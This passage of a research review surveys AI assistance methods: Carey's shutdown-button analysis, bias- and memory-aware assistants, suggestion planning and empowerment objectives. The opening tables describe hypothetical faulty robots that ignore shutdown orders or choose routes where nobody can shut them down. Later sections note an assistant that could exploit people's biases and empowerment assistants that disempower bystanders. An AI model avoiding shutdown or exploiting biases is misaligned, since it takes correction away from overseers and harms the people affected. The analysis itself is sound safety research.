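| the robot decides whether to follow the order | ignores it | negative |
| the program forces the robot to obey | shuts down | 0.9 |
| the same, but the robot can take a route on which nobody can shut it down | takes that route | negative |
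| the same, with a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, but so does a robot without the fault | 0 |
| the same, with a shutdown reward equal to what the robot expects from carrying on | shuts down if the other route has a small cost, avoids shutdown if it has a small benefit | 0.9 or negative |

In the second row, the human orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the robot disobeys. A working robot earns 1 point and a faulty one earns nothing. The last design, utility indifference, aims to make the robot neither seek nor avoid shutdown, but a trivial side benefit, such as another use for the parts in its shutdown button, is enough to break this indifference.

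Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check rigorously, in a robot that has no incentive to damage or avoid it. The module should work even if the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks assistance games could describe such a robot, but does not give a full design.

### What a correct prior has to cover

Defenders of the approach can reply that a robot with a correct prior and reward function disobeys only when this is better for the human on average, and that it keeps listening for as long as it can learn something useful from orders. Carey accepts this theorem but doubts that real systems can meet its conditions.

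The robot would have to be either right or suitably uncertain about everything that could matter, including people's goals, their mistakes and the effects of its own actions. Designers also have to use approximations, any of which could contain a serious error. A shutdown button exists for cases in which the other safeguards have failed, so it is of little use if it works only when the rest of the program is correct.

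The test for missing features catches only some errors. In another of Carey's examples, the human can take a good action or a bad one and always takes the good one, but the robot's software registers both as the same action. The robot predicts the human perfectly, so it passes a test of those predictions. It then takes the bad action every time, so if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down.

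A correct prior is also difficult to specify because it must include the right probabilities for the ways people err. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone cannot supply these probabilities, because they depend partly on a judgement about which choices count as mistakes.

Even a robot that is right about the human can be hard to correct quickly if it expects no signals, as in the block-building task. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives a general limit for two goals. Suppose k actions are equally good for the true goal, all of them are also among the m best actions for the rival goal, and the robot's belief in the true goal is b. After one of these actions, that belief can rise to at most

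m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

however reliably the human acts. With b = 0.2 and k = 1, the limit is 0.33 for m = 2 and 0.56 for m = 5. A single action can therefore make the true goal the likelier one only if the rival goal allows at least five equally good actions.

Deferring to the human would remain valuable if the assistant's prior were correct, but designers can't count on that. They can reduce the harm from a wrong model by leaving the human in control, and they can make the model more accurate by including the human's limits in the hidden state.

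### An assistant that expects biases

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, describe an assistant that infers both a person's reward function and their biases while it advises them. The parameters of both are part of the hidden state. The assistant only gives advice of the form "have you considered doing this?", and the human takes every action. "Zero-shot" means that the assistant has no earlier data about the person.

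The human model has two steps. The person first thinks of an action, according to the Boltzmann formula. They then compare it with the suggestion and switch with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−K · gain))

where "gain" is how much better the suggestion looks to them. With K = 1, they switch to a suggestion that looks 2 points better with probability 0.88. Biases enter through how good each action looks, or through which actions the person considers at all.

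One of the test problems is planning a day trip. Some of the simulated people have an anchoring bias, which makes them refuse to add any place more than 500 metres from their current route, however much they would enjoy it. Suppose, in a simplified version of this problem, that someone rejects a distant art gallery and then accepts a nearby one. People accept a place they would like 90% of the time and any other place 10% of the time, except that those with the bias never accept a distant place. The prior probability is 0.5 that the person likes art and 0.5 that they have the bias.

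| Belief | After the rejection | After the acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| likes art, if the assistant considers the bias | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| has the bias | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| likes art, if the assistant ignores the bias | 0.10 | 0.50 |

An assistant that ignores the bias treats the first answer as strong evidence against art, and the second answer only returns it to its initial belief. An assistant that accounts for the bias can explain both answers and learns from them that it should suggest art close to the route.

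The assistant chooses its advice with a tree search similar to POMCP. It runs hundreds of thousands of simulations, each of which draws one possible person, with a particular goal and biases, from the assistant's belief and tries suggestions on that person. This lets the assistant find suggestions that are worth making because of what it will learn from the person's reaction.

The day-trip problem has 100 places to visit, and the trip can last at most 12 hours. De Peuter and Kaski ran it 75 times, and about half of the simulated people had the bias. They compared their advisor with several alternatives, including reward-learning systems that first watched or questioned the person and then planned the trip alone. From the 18th interaction onwards, people with the advisor had significantly better trips than people with any of these alternatives. A version that could also change the plan itself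 was ahead from the eighth interaction, but people could no longer stop it from making a bad change.

The advisor identified who had the bias with 95% accuracy after two interactions. From the 11th interaction, it did significantly better than versions that assumed everyone had the bias or nobody did. Before that, the bias made little difference because there were still good places close to the route.

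In the other problem, a person decides how much of three products to make, without knowing exactly how much customers will want. The simulated people over- or underestimate demand by varying amounts. Average rewards over 20 runs were:

| Who decides | Reward |
|---|---|
| person alone | 123.7 |
| reward learning, then automation | 165.6 |
| person with advisor that assumes no bias | 175.5 |
| person with advisor that infers the bias | 185.5 |
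| automation that knows the true reward function | 187.6 |

Having an advisor at all accounted for most of the improvement over the person acting alone, and inferring the bias added a smaller but significant amount.

De Peuter and Kaski think advice did so well largely because people can ignore bad suggestions, whereas an automated system's mistakes change the plan directly. This protects people only if they recognise bad advice. Some biases could make them follow it, and an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases.

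Every person in these tests was simulated using the model that the assistant assumed. The tests therefore show that the assistant can separate goals from biases when it knows what kind of bias to look for. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the human model already contains normative assumptions, namely that people usually prefer what is better for them and that refusing distant places is a bias rather than a dislike of walking. The method is also slow, with a day-trip run using about ten hours of processor time on average.

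### What the human remembers

People also make poor choices because they forget things. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who choose well given what they remember, but whose memories fade. Someone who searches odd places for a lost phone may be acting sensibly on a faulty memory of where they last used it.

Their test is a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T is the right one. At every step, the person may forget each sighting of the object, with a probability that is fixed for that person. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated person for each of 11 forgetting rates, and the best behaviour changed with the rate:

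| Chance of forgetting per step | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | looks once and walks to the right arm |
| 0.4 | looks several times before leaving |
| 0.7 | forgets on the way and goes back to check |
| 1 | does not look and guesses |

An observer who assumed perfect memory would find the second and third people irrational. But with a 0.4 chance of forgetting at each step, the memory of a single sighting survives three steps with probability 0.22. If the person also looked on each of the two steps before that sighting, the chance that at least one memory survives is 0.37.

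The assistant faces a POMDP whose state has three parts: the world, what the person remembers, and how fast they forget. The assistant can see the world, including which arm is correct, so it knows the goal and only the person's memory and forgetting rate are hidden. It can do nothing, remind the person of something they saw, or suggest a move, which carries a larger penalty than a reminder. In the model, people always believe reminders but accept a suggested move only when they are unsure what to do.

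The assistant tracks the two hidden parts with one particle filter inside another. The outer filter holds possible forgetting rates, and for each rate, the inner filter holds guesses about what the person remembers now. If someone turns back towards the object, high forgetting rates gain weight. Zhu and colleagues first tested this inference on people acting without assistance. The average error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78.

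They then used PPO to train the assistant to choose the type of help. It rarely interrupted people whose rate was 0.3 or less. For rates from 0.4 to 0.8, it gave more reminders and suggestions, usually just before the turn. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on suggesting moves, because the person would probably forget a reminder immediately.

As in the day-trip tests, the simulated people came from the same family of models that the assistant used. The assistant also knew how the maze worked and what forgetting looks like, so it had to infer only the rate of forgetting. A real person may forget some things faster than others or remember things that never happened. Zhu and colleagues say their memory model is probably too simple for realistic behaviour.

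### When the best plan is bad advice

An assistant that knows the goal can still give harmful advice if it misjudges whether people will follow it. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a problem with only two choices. In kitchen terms, a cook can make toast, worth 0.5 points, or start a soufflé, which requires a second decision that earns 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. A cook working alone makes toast, and would make the second decision at random if they ever started a soufflé.

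The best plan for the task is to start the soufflé and then make the right decision, so an assistant that suggests the best action at each step recommends both. Suppose the cook accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done alone. They start the soufflé with probability α, and once they have started, it is worth α points on average. The total is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

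| Chance of accepting each suggestion | Average with this advice | Average alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When α is below 0.5, the advice does more harm than good because it leaves the cook needing further help, which they often ignore. The assistant should suggest toast instead.

The solution is to plan for how the person will respond to the advice. Dieckow and Murena build a modified MDP in which the person takes the suggested action with probability α and otherwise follows their own choice. The best policy in this MDP is the best way to advise that person, and they prove that it never does worse than the person alone. The proof assumes that the assistant knows α and what the person would do without advice.

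If it does not, it can learn both by Bayes' rule. The probability that the person takes action a is

α · [1 if a was the suggestion, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) · π(a | s)

where π is what they would do alone. Say the assistant thinks α is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the person does what it suggests. If they would have done so anyway 90% of the time, its belief in the higher value rises only to 0.52. If they would have done so only 10% of the time, it rises to 0.75. The assistant learns most about a person's willingness to accept advice from suggestions they would not have thought of themselves.

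Dieckow and Murena tested this on simulated people who walk across a grid to a target and are attracted or repelled by landmarks. Across 20 random sets of these preferences, advice planned for the person earned more reward on average than advice based on the best route, especially when people seldom accepted suggestions. An assistant that had to learn about the person did as well as one that already knew them when α was 0.3 or less. When people became less willing to listen over time, it learned to save its suggestions for the most important moments.

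An assistant that plans for the person can still have a wrong model of them. Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often people would accept its advice, the same mistake as in the soufflé example. Dieckow and Murena have not yet tested the method with real people, whose willingness to listen may depend on the quality of earlier advice.

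## Empowerment: helping without guessing the goal

An assistant that chooses from a list of possible goals cannot infer a goal that is missing from the list, whatever the human does. Some researchers therefore design assistants that don't guess the goal and instead try to increase what the human is able to bring about. For example, a robot that clears a blocked hallway helps everyone who has to walk through it, wherever they are going.

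### Counting what a person can bring about

The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that a person's next T actions can carry about the state they lead to:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a₁…a_T) of I(a₁…a_T ; s_T | s)

Here p is a probability distribution over the actions, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information the actions give about the final state s_T. The formula contains no goal, and because it takes the maximum over p, it measures what the person could do rather than what they are likely to do.

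If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*. Suppose someone on a grid can stay put or step into any neighbouring cell that has no block in it:

| Open neighbouring cells | Cells reachable in one step, including their own | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
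| 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 4 | 5 | 2.32 bits |

The first opening adds a whole bit and the fourth adds only 0.32, even if the person's goal is behind the fourth block.

When actions can go wrong, counting reachable states is not enough to measure empowerment. Someone who can aim for either of two cells, but ends up in the wrong one 10% of the time, has 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of 1. Standard algorithms can compute such values exactly, but *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Five actions over ten steps give about 9.8 million sequences.

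### Assistance via Empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, were the first to test an assistant of this kind with real users, as far as they knew. They add a term to the assistant's reward:

reward = original reward + c · empowerment of the human

The original reward covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts.

In the paper's introductory example, a robot controls four doors. A robot that infers goals might open door B for someone who wants to go through C, whereas one that maximises empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

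They compared the two approaches in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated human, either in a corner or in the centre. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the human reached the goal, with the average number of steps in the successful trials:

| Assistant | Human in a corner | Human in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
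| infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

Inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The human then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and the two stayed there until time ran out. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block away.

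The third row is weaker evidence against inference than it looks, because the true goal was on the list. With a better model of the human, the assistant could have taken the waiting as a sign that something was in the way.

For continuous movement, Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with a proxy that can be computed fast enough to use while a person is playing. The program simulates a few random sequences of actions and measures the variance of the final positions. This variance can come from noise as well as from the person's actions, so a boat drifting in a storm would score well even if its rudder were broken. In the grid, the proxy still succeeded in at least 99% of trials, but took more steps than true empowerment.

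In a test of this method for shared autonomy, twenty people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A "copilot" program could override their commands. It was not given the flags' location, but it had access to the last 20 commands. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the empowerment term and 50 with one trained without it.

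People landed successfully 33% of the time with the first copilot and 17% with the second (p < 0.0001). The first had learned to slow and steady the craft, which left the player to steer. But when Du and colleagues made c too large, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing.

Both copilots also earned reward in training for landing at the right place, so the goal still influenced what they learned. The study shows that empowerment can improve such a copilot, but it did not include one that explicitly inferred the goal.

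*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer and Malinowski, 2021) describes a closely related assistant that maximises the number of states another agent can reach.

### Influence that people actually use

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses "effective empowerment", a measure designed to be learnable by a program in larger environments. It depends on how the human behaves. Someone at a fork could go left or right, so their ordinary empowerment is 1 bit. But if they always turn left, knowing their action reveals nothing new, so their effective empowerment is 0.

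The assistant's reward is an estimate of

log [ P(later state | present state, human's action) / P(later state | present state) ]

Suppose the human is equally likely to choose either of two doors, which lead to different rooms. Knowing the choice raises the probability of the room the human enters from 0.5 to 1, so the reward is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the assistant makes both doors lead to the same room, the reward is 0.

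Myers and colleagues estimate this ratio by contrastive learning. Neural networks turn each moment of a game, and each later state, into a list of numbers, and a score measures how well two lists match. Training makes a moment's match score higher with a state that followed it than with states from elsewhere. The assistant's reward is the difference between the match scores from a network that receives the human's action and one that doesn't.

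In the grid with two blocks, this method did about as well as Du and colleagues' assistant, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks it did much better, while the older assistant did worse than one that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated human trained by imitation. The table shows average rewards:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
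|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one game, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot. It then followed the human's lead and added another onion to that pot, even though a second pot was nearly full and so closer to being ready.

The inference method in this table was a weak baseline, since it did no better than random actions in one kitchen and much worse than random in another. Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people.

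### Writing only the predictable code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants, which often guess what a programmer wants and write a long block of code that is partly wrong. Its method, Empower, trains a language model to write only the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

The method needs only finished programs, not ratings from people. Ellis and colleagues cut each program at a random point and use a language model to estimate how likely the code that follows is. They keep the longest continuation whose total probability is above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold they choose, and train the assistant to suggest it.

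With η = 0.32, the limit is 0.80. Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The first three together have probability 0.81, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.32, below the limit, so the assistant learns to stop after three. This relates to empowerment because predictable code carries little information about what comes next, so the human loses little influence by not typing it. The approximation is only rough, because an unpredictable choice, such as a variable's name, may have no effect on what the program does.

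In the main test, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant:

| Assistant | Solved, Gemma-3-27B as programmer | Solved, Llama-3.3-70B as programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 28.2% |
| trained to write the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| untrained, at most 10 tokens | 6.4% | 15.6% |
| untrained, any length | 6.4% | 17.0% |

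(A token is a word or part of a word.) Empower was the best of these assistants, but the test did not include a programmer working alone, so it doesn't show how much Empower helped.

Eighteen people then tried both Empower, with a looser threshold, and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. Fourteen (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 from the other model, and people accepted 8.1% of them, against 6.2%. They therefore accepted roughly 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other model, so the main benefit was fewer and shorter interruptions. People also deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower, 9.6 characters per suggestion instead of 12.9.

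How much this idea can help depends on how much of the work is predictable. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, the assistant that only predicted the player's next move built almost nothing. The idea may work better for programming, since programs contain a lot of routine code, but Ellis and colleagues have tested it only on competition problems.

### Options that lead nowhere

Finishing a task usually means giving up options. A cook with flour, eggs and cheese can make pancakes or an omelette, but putting the flour in the bowl rules out the omelette. An assistant whose only goal was to keep both dishes possible would have a reason to keep the flour out of the bowl. Myers and colleagues give a more serious example. Having a child leaves a couple with fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to stop them from having the child.

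More options can also be useless from the start. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant can maximise empowerment while leaving every goal out of reach. In the paper's example, a human has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. The assistant can either let the human pursue the goals, or block all four and switch on a board with seven switches that affect nothing else.

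- With the board, the human can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each step. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- With the goals available, the human can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none. That makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits.

The assistant chooses the board. Adding switches or steps makes its preference for the board as strong as one likes.

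Under stronger assumptions, empowerment does guarantee the human some reward. Myers and colleagues prove that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, the human's average reward is at least (e/K) · √(effective empowerment), where K is the constant in the Boltzmann formula. The proof assumes that the human is Boltzmann-rational, can eventually reach every state, and has goals spread evenly over all the states. The last assumption fails in the example with seven useless switches, because nobody's goals are spread evenly over the switches' positions.

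In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove a related guarantee for small worlds where rewards favour no state in advance. Even there, the state with more empowerment is not always the better one. Suppose someone wants to reach one of three rooms, each equally likely to be the goal. From one junction they can always reach either of two rooms, but never the third. From another they can aim for any of the three, but end up in each of the wrong ones 10% of the time. The first junction has more empowerment (1 bit, against about 0.66), but the second gives them a better chance of reaching the right room (80%, against 67%).

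| | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| chance of reaching the room they want | 67% | 80% |
| empowerment | 1 bit | 0.66 bits |

Ji and colleagues also show that if some states matter much more than others, empowerment can be arbitrarily large yet almost useless for earning reward.

### What the assistant still has to know

An assistant that does not guess the goal still needs to know what the human can do. Du and colleagues' robot must know that the person does not fit through door A. In the grid, their assistant assumes that the human can enter any free neighbouring cell, which would be wrong for someone in a wheelchair facing a step. Effective empowerment avoids some of these assumptions by learning from behaviour. However, the assistant then needs to observe the human's actions, and it can learn to support bad habits as readily as good ones.

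Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that brings goals back in without guessing which one is true:

power = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability, discounted for delay, that the human would reach goal g if they tried, and ζ > 1 gives extra weight to goals they can reach reliably. The seven switches would count only if somebody might want them in a particular position. But the assistant now needs a set of possible goals and a model of how the human would pursue each one, so a wrong model can mislead it too, although it never has to decide what this particular person wants.

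### Who loses control

Helping one person can also take control away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, an assistant and a bystander in 400 randomly generated 5 × 5 grids with walls and boxes. They counted how often the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
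|---|---|---|
| push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one grid, the empowerment assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. In another, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because moving it would not have helped the user.

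The two kinds of assistant differed significantly only in the last two rows, where the inferring assistant did more harm. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as a nuisance and froze the bystander. The empowerment assistant already modelled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

Maximising the sum of both people's empowerment helped the bystander in about half of the grids where the first assistant had done harm, but the user earned significantly less reward. Heitzig and Potham would instead give more weight to whoever has less power. In the simplest version of their formula, two people with 2 bits each together score 1, while a pair with 3 bits and 1 bit scores 0.68, although both pairs have 4 bits in total. So far they have worked out the consequences only for simple, stylised situations.

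### Choosing between the two

Inference works better than empowerment when the assistant has a short, complete list of goals and the human's actions distinguish between them. Du and colleagues reach the same conclusion. In the centre of their grid, the human needed 2.57 steps with inference and 4.80 with empowerment. Inference is also better when the human cannot finish the job alone, because the assistant then has to commit to a particular result.

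Empowerment makes more sense when a wrong guess would be hard to undo and the human can finish the job once an obstacle is gone, as in steadying a spacecraft or writing routine code. The true goal may also be missing from the possibilities the robot considers, which is a stronger reason to use empowerment than a large number of goals. A large number is not a sufficient reason by itself, since AssistanceZero could infer houses from far more possibilities than anyone could list.

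Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, for example by switching to empowerment when inference stops making progress. A robot that solves an assistance POMDP already does something similar when it boils the water before it knows whether the human wants tea or coffee. But it values an option only to the extent that the human might want it, and it stops keeping the alternatives open once the human's goal is clear enough.
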